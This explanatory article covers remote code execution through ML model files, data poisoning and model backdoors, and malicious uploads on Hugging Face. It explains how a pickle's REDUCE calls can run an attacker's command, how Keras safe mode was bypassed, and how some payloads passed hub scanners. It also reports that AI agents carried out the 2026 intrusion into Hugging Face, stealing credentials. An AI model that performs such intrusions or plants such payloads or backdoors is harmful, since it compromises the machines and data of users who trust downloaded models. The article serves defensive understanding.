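# Remote code execution through machine learning models, and why data poisoning research sets it apart

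## Model files, remote code execution and data poisoning

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called weights, that a training procedure works out from examples. Developers store the weights in a model file, also called a checkpoint, and often publish it for others to download. Some model files can also hold instructions, which a computer carries out when it loads the file. An attacker who writes those instructions can therefore run a program of their choice on somebody else's machine, which security engineers call remote code execution. In data poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training examples so that the model learns to give the answers the attacker wants. Both attacks can reach a victim through the same download, but researchers mostly study them separately.

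### From training data to the first answer

Suppose a university lab builds a model that recognises road signs in photographs, and an engineer at a small company, who has never met anyone at the lab, wants to use it.

The lab first needs photographs with labels such as "stop" or "speed limit". Collecting and labelling them is expensive, so labs often take them from public datasets or the web, which gives an attacker the first opportunity to tamper with the data. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put other content there. Hershkovitz (2026) notes in *Data Poisoning Primer* that routine cleaning, such as removing duplicates, can remove the irregularities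 that would have revealed the tampering.

Next, the training program runs the model on a batch of photographs, measures how far its answers are from the labels using a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Someone who controls this program can change the resulting model without altering any photographs. The risk is greatest when the lab pays an outside firm to do the training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, treats this as a separate setting, in which an untrusted contractor trains the whole model and the customer can do little more than check its accuracy on separate examples.

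When training ends, the weights exist only in the computer's memory. A program has to save them to a file, and another program has to rebuild the model in memory from that file, a step called deserialisation. The developer usually writes the saving program with a machine learning library such as PyTorch, and whoever reuses the model writes a loading program with the same library (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PICKLEBALL*). Between these steps, the developer uploads the file to a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted about 752,000 models in July 2024 (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024, *Models Are Codes*) and around 2.1 million by January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*).

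From the upload onwards, an attacker need not have had anything to do with the training. Siddiq and colleagues set out three routes for someone who wants to slip in harmful code:

- The attacker copies the lab's model, adds the code and republishes the result from another account as an improved version.
- The attacker steals the lab's login and changes the files in the lab's own repository, where the download count and the lab's good name now help the attacker.
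- The attacker changes the files on their way to the user, for instance on a mirror site or in the cache where a computer keeps earlier downloads. The copy on the hub then stays clean, and the engineer may go on loading the altered one without any further network traffic.

The engineer then loads the model, often with a single line of Python. The library fetches the files, rebuilds the model and returns it. If the files contain instructions that run on loading, those instructions run before the engineer has given the model any photographs. The engineer then passes in a picture and gets the first answer, "stop". An attacker who controls what is in the picture can also act at this stage, because a sticker on a real sign can trigger behaviour that someone planted during training.

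### What a model file holds

The weights are long arrays of numbers that are meaningful only within a particular arrangement of calculations (how many layers, of what kind, in what order), which developers call the architecture. A published model therefore needs settings that describe its architecture, either in the same file as the weights or in an accompanying one. Zhao and colleagues sorted 15 popular model formats by what they store and judged whether an attacker could inject code into each.

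| Formats | What they store | Code injection, as Zhao and colleagues judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| pickle, marshal, joblib, dill, cloudpickle | Architecture and weights | Possible |
| SavedModel, Checkpoint, TFLite, HDF5 | Architecture and weights | Possible in part, through custom components |
| GGUF, ONNX | Architecture and weights | No known way |
| Safetensors, JSON, MsgPack, NPY/NPZ | Weights only | No known way |

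Pickle, in the first row, is Python's built-in storage format, and its files consist of instructions that the loader carries out. The third row needs some caution because Kellas and colleagues count ONNX among the formats with operations that an attacker could abuse in specific settings, although they know of no real attack that did so. Besides numbers, GGUF files for chatbots can also carry a chat template, a small script that formats each conversation before the model reads it.

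A repository can also hold ordinary Python files alongside the model file, for legitimate reasons. Siddiq and colleagues explain that early neural networks used standard layers, which a settings file could describe completely. Newer designs often use non-standard ones. A researcher who invents a new way of encoding the order of words in a sentence, for example, has to publish the Python code for it, or every user would have to rewrite it. This code runs on the user's computer during loading if the user allows it, usually by setting an option in the line of Python that loads the model. So the presence of code does not show that a model is malicious, and users cannot stay safe simply by refusing every model that comes with code.

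### Remote code execution

In remote code execution, a distant attacker runs a program of their choice on the victim's computer. The host is the computer that loads or runs the model, and the payload is the part of the attack that does the harm. Kellas and colleagues list payloads that researchers have found in models on Hugging Face, including programs that steal login credentials, programs that collect details about the machine, and reverse shells, which open a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker so that the attacker can type commands into the victim's computer.

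In "remote code execution", the word "remote" refers to where the attacker is, so the term can apply even when an engineer sitting at the host loads the file and nobody has broken in over the network. Microsoft explains the word this way in *Input Method Editor (IME) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024), which describes a flaw in a Windows component for typing characters that a keyboard lacks. Microsoft scored the attack as "local", since it takes place on the user's machine, and noted that the attacker had to send the user a malicious file and persuade them to open it. It adds that some people call this kind of exploit arbitrary code execution instead. A malicious model file fits the description well, because the attacker may be on another continent and may never have connected to the host before the file ran. The attack depends on the victim's action, a reliance covered by *User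 Execution*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE.

An operating system decides what a program may do largely by which account started it. The engineer started the loader, so the payload runs with the engineer's permissions. It can read any file the engineer can, use the network, and collect any passwords or access keys within the engineer's reach. Siddiq and colleagues write of "full system access", which is a little strong, since a payload running under an ordinary account is limited to that account's permissions unless it also exploits a second flaw. On a developer's own machine, that limit may not offer much protection, because the ordinary account has access to the valuable data.

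### Data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from about 2016, when attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter into letting other malicious mail through later. The filter kept learning from incoming mail, so the attackers could try to poison it just by sending messages.

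In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure or the weights directly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by whether the victim receives poisoned data to train on or a model the attacker has already trained. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off a random selection of a model's units at each training step. By manipulating that randomness, the attacker makes the finished model less accurate on chosen classes. The road-sign model, for example, might become bad at recognising "give way" signs even though none of the training photographs had been changed.

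A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the standard example, from 2017, the attacker digitally placed stickers on stop signs in the training images to induce particular misclassifications, as Fendley and colleagues recount. The attacker also changed the labels of those images, so the model learned to connect the sticker with the wrong label but still classified signs without the sticker correctly. Three numbers describe how well such an attack works. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker changed, so 100 altered photographs out of 10,000 is a rate of 1%. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's result. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants clean performance to stay the same, because that is what a customer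 normally tests.

Data poisoning and model poisoning can each produce a backdoor, but poisoning does not always involve a trigger. Cinà and colleagues also describe indiscriminate attacks, which raise a model's error rate on inputs in general, and targeted attacks, which make it get a few specific inputs wrong without the attacker altering them.

Authors use "backdoor" and "poisoning" inconsistently. In ordinary computer security a backdoor is a hidden way into a machine, and Zhao and colleagues use it in that sense when they list what malicious code can install. They also call their subject "code poisoning", though it has nothing to do with what a model learns. Vassilev and colleagues include "malicious code" from suppliers in their account of model poisoning, and MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* puts altered weights and embedded malware under one heading. A reader who sees "poisoned model"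 has to check whether the author means the weights or a program in the file.

Remote code execution and data poisoning can both happen through a supply-chain attack, which reaches the victim through a component obtained from someone else. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026, lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as such components in an AI system. The term "supply chain" describes only the attack's route, so the harm can vary. The possible results in the guidance include leaked training data, degraded performance and the execution of malicious code.

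### Threat models and scope

Before security researchers test an attack or a defence, they write a threat model, which describes the attacker they are defending against. Cinà and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, and what the attacker can change. The study covers only attacks that fit this description.

Kellas and colleagues built a defence against malicious pickle files. In their threat model, the attacker can manipulate the pickle instructions in a model file and aims to run arbitrary Python code. They leave tampering with the weights to insert a backdoor out of scope, calling it an "orthogonal" problem that needs its own layer of defence. Vassilev and colleagues instead cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave those that look more like traditional cyberattacks to existing taxonomies. They still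 call all of the supply-chain risks "critical" to the security of AI systems, including the ones they don't cover.

Calling an attack "out of scope" therefore limits what a reader may conclude from a study's results, but it does not imply that the attack is rare, weak or already solved. A test in which a loader stops every malicious program provides no evidence about backdoored weights. Similarly, a method that finds backdoors may not check whether opening the file runs a program.

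The engineer might download two road-sign models from the same hub. The first recognises every sign correctly, with or without a sticker, but while it was loading, a hidden payload copied the engineer's passwords to a server abroad. Testing the model's answers would not reveal the theft, because models with embedded malware "may still operate as expected", according to MITRE's *Embed Malware*. The second file contains only weights. Loading it runs none of the attacker's instructions and leaves the engineer's computer as safe as before, but the model reads a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. Its attacker did not need to hack the system's code or network, as Hershkovitz says of poisoning in general.

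## How loading a pickled model runs code

The engineer's first road-sign model copied passwords to a server abroad while loading. If that model came in a pickle file, the attacker did not need to find a bug in the engineer's software. A pickle file is a small program, and loading the file runs it. An ordinary pickle file of weights can make hundreds of function calls as it loads, and a malicious one uses the same instructions to call a function the attacker chose.

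### The pickle machine

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a "pickle machine", a simple computer that exists only inside the loader. The machine carries out each instruction in the file once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP.

The machine keeps its objects in two places, the stack and the memo. The stack is a pile, and instructions can push objects onto the top or pop them off. The memo is a numbered list of objects that later instructions will reuse. At STOP, the machine returns the object on top of the stack as the result of loading. For example, a file that stores the list [7, 8] has instructions to push an empty list, push 7 and 8, move the two numbers into the list, and stop.

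The virtual machine that runs pickle files cannot do arithmetic, repeat an instruction or choose between two courses of action. However, a few of its instructions call existing Python functions, and through them a pickle file can do almost anything that Python can do. The developers say the machine has "no function calls", which is true in the sense that a pickle file cannot define a function and then call it.

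Pickle needs these instructions because it has built-in support only for simple objects such as numbers, text and lists. To rebuild a PyTorch object, the loader has to run some of PyTorch's own code. It does so in four steps:

1. The file supplies the name of a callable, which is a function or class that a program can invoke. The name has two parts: a module (a collection of Python code) and the callable's name within that module.
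2. The loader imports the module, unless it is already in memory, and pushes the callable on to the stack. The instruction for this is GLOBAL, or STACK_GLOBAL in newer files.
3. More instructions push the arguments, meaning the inputs for the callable, and TUPLE bundles them into a single object, a tuple.
4. REDUCE pops the tuple and the callable, invokes the callable with those arguments, and pushes the result on to the stack.

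The result can then be used as an argument to another call. Kellas and colleagues also point to NEWOBJ, which creates an object from a class, and BUILD, which fills in an object's saved attributes. BUILD can run code too, because the machine calls the class's own method for restoring attributes if it has one.

### What `__reduce__` contributes to a saved file

For most objects, pickle records the class and attributes. On loading, it creates an empty object of that class and restores the attributes. A class can replace this procedure by defining a method named `__reduce__`. According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, the method normally returns a tuple of two to six items. The first is a callable that will create the object, and the second is a tuple of arguments for it. The optional items mostly hold further data to load into the object after it is created. Pickle writes the callable's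 name and the arguments into the file, followed by a REDUCE instruction.

Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a toy library that stores the weights of a tensor, an array of numbers, in a separate file. The tensor's `__reduce__` method returns the filename and a function that reads such files. The saved pickle therefore contains an instruction to call that function with that filename instead of the tensor's weights.

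The `__reduce__` method runs on the computer that saves the file, and the computer that loads it receives only the callable's name and arguments. Pickle does not store the function's code, so loading stops with an error if the function doesn't already exist on the loading computer. Python's developers left code out on purpose, so that programmers could correct a mistake in a class and still load objects saved earlier. This does little to stop an attacker, because every normal Python installation includes functions that start other programs, and the attacker only has to name one and supply a command as its argument.

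### Rebuilding one tensor

A PyTorch model file consists mostly of tensors. Since version 1.6, PyTorch has saved it by default as a ZIP archive. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) describes the archive's layout. The file `data.pkl` holds the pickle instructions, and separate files in a folder named `data` hold the tensors' numbers. The instructions therefore only have to supply each tensor's name, its shape and the location of its numbers.

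*Loading Torch Model Details*, an online walkthrough, follows the instructions for loading the first tensor in a Llama language model. This tensor is a grid with 4,096 columns and 128,256 rows, one row for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The table shows the stack after each step, with the top at the right. It leaves out the memo and two objects that stay beneath the ones shown: the tensor's name and an empty dictionary that will collect the finished tensors.

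| Step | What the instructions do | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL imports PyTorch's rebuilding function | `rebuild` |
| 2 | MARK pushes a marker, twice; other instructions push five items that identify the stored numbers | `rebuild`, mark, mark, "storage", 16-bit type, "0", "cpu", 525336576 |
| 3 | TUPLE bundles everything above the upper marker | `rebuild`, mark, (the five items) |
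| 4 | BINPERSID exchanges the bundle for the numbers in file 0 | `rebuild`, mark, numbers |
| 5 | Several instructions push four more arguments | `rebuild`, mark, numbers, 0, (128256, 4096), (4096, 1), False |
| 6 | GLOBAL imports Python's ordered dictionary, and another instruction pushes an empty tuple | `rebuild`, mark, numbers, 0, (128256, 4096), (4096, 1), False, `OrderedDict`, |
| 7 | REDUCE invokes `OrderedDict` with no arguments | `rebuild`, mark, numbers, 0, (128256, 4096), (4096, 1), False, {} |
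| 8 | TUPLE bundles everything above the remaining marker | `rebuild`, (numbers, 0, (128256, 4096), (4096, 1), False, {}) |
| 9 | REDUCE invokes `rebuild` with those six arguments | the finished tensor |

The six arguments in step 8 are the ones that the tensor's own version of `__reduce__` returns in PyTorch's *Source code for torch._tensor*. The first is the numbers, laid end to end in a single line of 525,336,576. The 0 is the offset, the position in that line where the tensor starts. Next comes the shape, and after it the stride, which is how far to move along the line to go down one row (4,096 places) or across one column (one place). Counting from zero, the number in row *i* and column *j* is therefore at

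position = 0 + 4096 × *i* + 1 × *j*.

For the last row and column, 128,255 and 4,095, this gives 525,336,575, which is the last position in the line. "False" means that PyTorch doesn't need to work out how to adjust these numbers in training. The empty dictionary stands in for hooks, which are functions that a developer can attach to a tensor to run during training. PyTorch doesn't save these hooks.

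The machine then does the same for the other 290 tensors. Each tensor takes two REDUCE instructions, so loading a file that only restores weights involves 582 function calls.

### Why any callable will do

None of these steps requires the function to come from PyTorch. The machine looks up whatever name the file gives and later calls whatever sits below the tuple of arguments on the stack. Python's developers confirm that, by default, the loader imports any class or function the file names. If the file names a function that starts programs and supplies a command instead of a tensor's shape, the same steps run that command with the engineer's permissions. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, showed this on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They added a harmless call to its pickle file that listed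 the files in the current folder.

The pickle attack uses only instructions that work as the documentation describes, whereas many other attacks on software exploit memory bugs. In a typical memory attack, a program copies data into a space that is too small for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory in a way that lets the attacker take control. Programmers can fix that bug without removing anything the program was meant to do. But if they stopped the pickle machine from calling functions, it could not load the tensor in the table. Other harmless objects also need to run code when they load. The documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. It cannot save the open file, so it saves the filename and line number, and on loading, its code reopens the file and moves to the right line.

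Up to Python 2.2, a pickle's REDUCE instruction could call only functions that a programmer had marked as safe. Python's developers removed this check in version 2.3, released in 2003, and gave up "any pretense" that people could safely load pickles from untrusted parties. In comments that Android republishes, they wrote that nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee this safety, and that "there isn't a use case that warrants the expense of such an analysis". Downloading models from strangers is now such a use case. The current documentation has a warning near the top: "Only unpickle data you trust."

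The timing also favours the attacker, because the loader returns the model only at STOP, after the machine has made every call in the file. The engineer therefore cannot test the model before those calls run. A loading error offers little protection, since any calls before the broken instruction have already happened. Even inspecting a file can be risky, because one of Python's command-line tools for displaying a pickle loads it first. For untrusted files, the developers recommend `pickletools`, which lists the instructions without carrying them out.

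### Why PyTorch uses pickle

Kellas and colleagues attribute the spread of pickle to its convenience. Pickle comes with Python, the main language for using machine learning models, and can store almost any Python object. PyTorch's save function uses pickle by default, so a developer can save one tensor, a dictionary of tensors or a custom structure with the same line of code. Casey and colleagues add that a PyTorch file, unlike a safetensors file, can hold the architecture and the current state of training as well as the weights.

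PyTorch's way of saving also preserves the connection between tensors that share stored data. In an example from PyTorch's developers, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and a second consists of the even numbers from the same data. If a user saves and reloads the two together, doubling the second tensor still changes the first. Saving each tensor as a separate list of numbers would lose that connection.

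Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about malicious pickles back to 2011, and the comment about Python 2.3 suggests that Python's developers had recognised the problem earlier. The risk was therefore already public when PyTorch, which first appeared in 2016, adopted the format. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default refused callables that are not on an approved list.

### How other formats compare

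Zhao and colleagues rated 15 formats and attributed the differences between them to a tension between flexibility and security. Pickle and its variants can create arbitrary Python objects, which makes them the most flexible and the most dangerous.

They considered JSON, a plain-text format for basic data, safe, but they assessed it as a container for weights. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined software that uses JSON to describe an entire model, including the Python classes the loader should create. They found six previously unknown flaws that let an attacker run code, three in Keras and three in Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. In one Skops flaw, the library silently switched to a pickle-type loader when a file was not a genuine Skops archive.

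The JSON in such a file is harmless text until the loader turns the names in it into Python objects, much as the pickle machine does. XGBoost, a library for models based on decision trees, also saves models as JSON but avoids the problem. Its models all share one structure, which is already in the library, so the file doesn't need to name any code. A user therefore learns more from what the loader does with a file's contents than from the name of the format.

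| File | Can an attacker's code run? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle and its variants | Yes, by design | During loading |
| Keras, safe mode off | Yes, by design | During loading |
| Keras, safe mode on | Only through flaws, such as those found in 2025 | During loading |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes, by design | Mainly when the model computes an answer |
| TorchScript, ONNX | Not from loading alone, in the published attacks | When the victim runs code taken from the file's metadata |
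| Safetensors | No known way | – |

### Functions stored in Keras models

Keras is a library for building neural networks, closely tied to Google's TensorFlow. For a standard layer, a model file needs only a name and settings. A Lambda layer instead wraps a function that the developer wrote, such as one that halves every number. To save this layer, Keras can store the function's compiled code in the model file, whereas pickle stores only a function's name. If the user sets no restrictions, the stored code runs when the model loads, a risk described in Keras's documentation.

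Since version 2.13, Keras has had a `safe_mode` setting, on by default, that makes the loader refuse these stored functions. It was designed for the newer `.keras` files, which are ZIP archives in which a JSON file describes the layers. Nobody had registered a flaw in the setting until Digregorio and colleagues reviewed the code by hand and found three ways to bypass it.

Exploiting the first flaw did not require a Lambda layer. Keras read each layer's class name from the JSON file and imported the class, but barely checked that the name belonged to a layer. An attacker could name an ordinary Python function instead, and Keras would call it during loading with arguments the attacker had arranged. Pickle follows the same steps by design, but Keras's developers had not intended this behaviour. The flaw was listed as CVE-2025-1550 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Keras 3.9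 then limited imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly its own.

The second bypass used those trusted modules. One of Keras's internal functions switches safe mode off, and a model file could call it while loading. Keras would then accept a stored function it should have refused. The call and the stored function could sit in the same archive, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A related flaw, CVE-2025-8747, let an attacker use another internal function to download files to the victim's computer. The attack worked with the default settings and required only that somebody load the model, according to OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws. Keras's developers responded with stricter checks on what a model file could import and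 blocked several internal functions.

The third flaw was the simplest. Keras could still open models in its older HDF5 format, but it silently ignored safe mode when loading them. Google's security team, which coordinates such reports, declined to fix this. It told Digregorio and colleagues that it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, and wrote, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway in version 3.11.3, which applies safe mode to HDF5 files too.

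The second flaw bypassed the fix for the first, which gives some support to Google's pessimism. Developers who let a loader turn names into objects must block every harmful function, because an attacker needs only one they missed. The fixes also protect only those who install them. Digregorio and colleagues found that after the release of version 3.9, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones, although they do not present this as rigorous proof of slow adoption.

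Users seem to trust Keras's safe mode more than Google does. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models to rate their comfort with two pieces of Keras code that differed only in whether safe mode was on. With it on, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number of people worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and recruited through social media and direct contacts, but the change is large. The word "safe" probably accounts for some of it.

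### TorchScript, SavedModel and ONNX

TorchScript is another way of saving PyTorch models, for use in programs that run without Python. Kellas and colleagues list it among the formats that permit executable content during loading, but Casey and colleagues describe a weaker attack. TorchScript lets a developer store metadata with a model, such as notes on how they produced it, and an attacker can put code there. Loading the model does not run that code. The victim has to be tricked into running it or has to use a loading script that the attacker supplied, and such a script could run malicious code whatever the model's format.

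TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores the weights together with a graph, a description of the operations that turn an input into an answer. Digregorio and colleagues classify the format as allowing code execution by design, and report that TensorFlow's own developers call it insecure for untrusted models. The danger comes mainly when the model runs, rather than when it is loaded, as with pickle. Zhao and colleagues note that custom operations, which TensorFlow does not supply, must be loaded explicitly when the model runs, and this leaves the attacker fewer opportunities. Digregorio and colleagues also cite research in which TensorFlow's existing functions gave a model access to files and the network while it computed an answer. With such a model, the attack might begin only when the engineer passes in the first photograph. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that had used the format.

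ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a graph, but the graph can contain only predefined operations, a limited set that external libraries can extend. Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely, and scikit-learn's developers call ONNX their "most secure solution" for saving models. Casey and colleagues nevertheless rate it unsafe because of the same attack they describe for TorchScript, in which the metadata contains code that the victim has to run. Safetensors also carries metadata and should fail the same test, yet they rate it safe. Their evidence is better read as showing that loading an ordinary ONNX file does not by itself run an attacker's code. Developers give up some flexibility for this security, since scikit-learn recommends ONNX only for using a finished model, and many of the library's models cannot be converted to it.

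## Malicious uploads found on Hugging Face

People have uploaded malicious model files to Hugging Face since at least March 2022, the date of the oldest one Zhao and colleagues found. Their 2024 search covered more than 90% of the models then on the hub and found 91 malicious models, plus nine datasets that ran malicious code. Security companies have since reported more cases, some with tens of thousands of downloads. Counting the computers these files harmed is much harder.

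### A search through 705,991 models

Zhao and colleagues worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to run a detection system called MalHug on the company's copy of Hugging Face for more than three months. MalHug checked 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, totaling 179.4 terabytes. Over 55% of the models used pickle or one of its variants.

MalHug examined the models without loading them, so that no payload could run. For each pickle file, it listed the instructions with Python's `pickletools` and looked for the names of risky functions, such as those that start other programs or open network connections. When it found one, it used Fickling, a tool from the security firm Trail of Bits, to translate the instructions into something close to ordinary Python. In one model, this exposed what looked like a whole Python script, stored as an argument to a function call. For Keras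 models, MalHug looked for Lambda layers and decompiled the functions inside them. For TensorFlow models, it only flagged operations that read or write files.

The use of a risky function does not prove an attack. Across models and datasets, the researchers listed 4,639 uses of risky functions and components. Of these, 4,231 were calls to `getattr`, which looks up an object's attribute by name. The researchers checked what those calls looked up and found nothing malicious.

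MalHug used taint analysis to work out what suspicious code did with its data. This method traces whether sensitive information flows from the places where it enters a program to the places where it can leave. Reading a computer's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys, may be harmless, and so may sending a web request, but code that sends those variables in a web request is probably stealing them. Taint analysis can miss commands written for the operating system instead of in Python, so MalHug also compared the code with known patterns of malicious text. Experienced researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

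Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 were in pickle or a variant of it, and 15 were Keras models with harmful Lambda layers. The main payloads gave an attacker control of the computer or stole sensitive information. The share of malicious uploads was highest in the first half of 2024, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that attacks were increasing. They may be right, but people had also had more time to report older malicious models and get them deleted before MalHug ran, which alone could produce the rise.

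### Attacks, demonstrations and cases in between

Security researchers also upload models that run code, to show that an attack works. Zhao and colleagues call these proofs of concept and consider them to pose no direct harm. They read the code to separate proofs of concept from real attacks, but still included proofs of concept as a category in their classification of malicious models and datasets. The number of uploads built to do harm is therefore lower than the headline total.

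Casey and colleagues define malicious models differently, counting any model that performs a dangerous operation, such as opening a network connection or running a command. By that definition, a researcher's demonstration that only lists the files in a folder could count as malicious.

Ten models from an account named "star23" show why it is difficult to distinguish research demonstrations from real attacks. Their descriptions said they were for research use and warned people not to download them. Zhao and colleagues found working reverse shells in the files that connected to servers in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The researchers treated the models as real attacks, which seems right because a researcher can prove that code ran without giving the owner of a distant server control of the machine. The warning also does not protect someone whose software downloads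 the model automatically.

One of the ten, "baller10", resembled "baller423/goober2", a repository that the security firm JFrog had reported in early 2024. It was the best-known find from JFrog's scan of Hugging Face for known exploits, which flagged around 100 models, according to the news item *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. JFrog's headline described a "silent backdoor", in the ordinary computer-security sense. Somebody later deleted the "baller423" account. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two accounts may be connected because their names and payloads are similar, although anyone with a copy of the first model could have reused its code. JFrog's 100 models and MalHug's 91 came from the same hub within a few months of each other, so adding the two counts would probably count some models twice.

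The next case to attract wide attention involved only two models. ReversingLabs (2025), another security company, announced on 6 February that year that it had found them on Hugging Face, where the hub's scanners had not marked them as unsafe. It named the technique "nullifAI" because it got past the AI community's protections. Both models were PyTorch files. Their payload checked whether it was running on Windows, Linux or a system such as macOS, then opened a reverse shell to a fixed address, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. *nullifAI*, a record of the case from the open-source software foundation CNCF, reports that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of hearing about them, and that developers improved Picklescan, an open-source scanner for pickle files, to recognise similar threats.

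ReversingLabs thought the two models looked more like a test of a new method than a campaign against particular victims, partly because neither imitated a popular model. An attacker may also run such a test before using a method, and anyone who loaded either file would still have given a stranger access to their computer.

Other uploads were more clearly meant to cause harm. Rapid7, also a security company, found attackers using PyTorch files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, which let someone control an infected computer from a distance.

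### Datasets that run code

The nine malicious datasets in the MalHug study attacked users through loading scripts, which are Python files that handle data stored in unusual formats or needing complicated preparation. At the time of the study, Hugging Face's `load_dataset` function ran a dataset's loading script by default. Only 6,578 of the 176,386 datasets had one, so about one script in 730 was malicious. That is roughly ten times the rate for models, although nine cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

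One script closed any running copy of Google's Chrome browser, extracted the stored passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server. Another collected the user's account name, details of the operating system and a list of running programs, and sent them off. Zhao and colleagues describe this second script as reconnaissance, which means gathering information an attacker could use later. But a researcher might collect much the same details as evidence that a script had run, so the second script's purpose is less clear than the first's.

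These attacks are delivered as data, but they are not data poisoning. If the road-sign engineer downloads a set of photographs with a malicious loading script, the script can steal the engineer's passwords before the training program reads any of the photographs. This can happen even if every photograph and label is correct and the engineer then deletes the dataset without training anything. In a poisoned dataset, the examples themselves are harmful, so removing a script would not help, and the attacker gains nothing until somebody trains a model on them.

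Hugging Face closed this route for its users in two steps. It first required their explicit permission before a loading script could run, then dropped support for the scripts in version 4.0.0 of its `datasets` library, released in July 2025. *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, a blog post on trackr.live, describes these changes. Its title refers to an attack on Hugging Face itself a year later.

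In that attack, in July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's own servers. The server was part of the system the company uses to process datasets, so nobody outside the company had to download the dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited weaknesses in a loader that accepted remote code and in the handling of a dataset's configuration. Elastic, a security software company, reports that the attack first exposed files on the server and then executed code. The intruder then collected login credentials and moved into several of Hugging Face's internal computer clusters over a weekend.

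AI agents carried out this intrusion from start to finish, and Hugging Face analysed a log of more than 17,000 of their actions. The agents still got in through the kind of weakness that Zhao and colleagues had described two years earlier, in which a dataset can make its loader run code. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

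### The fake Qwen2 models

In October 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, spread over seven accounts. Their owner passed them off as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the findings. The campaign began in September and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are also useful for mining cryptocurrency.

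The most popular repository contained no model. It relied on the option that lets Python files published with a model run when the model loads, so the attacker did not have to exploit a flaw in the victim's software. Once allowed to run, the script installed a cryptocurrency miner, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed any competing miners it found. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

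Pluto's researchers discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, deleted the linked accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared a few days later. The attacker then published a version that could break out of a container, an isolated environment in which companies often run such software, and take over the underlying server. Hugging Face's automated checks did not detect the threat in the most popular repository. They looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but this payload was ordinary Python code.

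Unusually, the report offers evidence that a payload worked on other people's machines. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000. The researchers also saw nine machines, which probably belonged to one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. They have not identified the attacker, but they think it was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, based on comments in the code, the location of the control servers and the hours of activity.

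The $5,000 includes only what the attacker earned from mining, and it is a small sum for a campaign with more than 32,000 downloads. A reverse shell on the same server could also have given access to passwords and company data. Antipov passes on advice to replace any credentials the server could reach, because deleting the miner may leave another way in.

An attacker had used the Qwen2 name in the same way before. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an incident report from 30 March, describes a repository with no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell. The file's size alone should have raised suspicion, because a genuine language model takes up at least hundreds of megabytes. At the time of discovery, the hub's scanners had either reported no problem or not yet finished their checks.

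### Undetected models, private hubs and downloads

These totals count only the malicious models that someone found. Zhao and colleagues had no good collection of known malicious models to test MalHug on, so they could not estimate how many it missed. They acknowledge that their list of risky functions may be incomplete. They found no models disguised to evade their kind of analysis, but a successful disguise would have kept a model out of their results. The nullifAI models and the most popular fake Qwen2 model had passed Hugging Face's checks, and the public knows about them only because outside researchers looked further.

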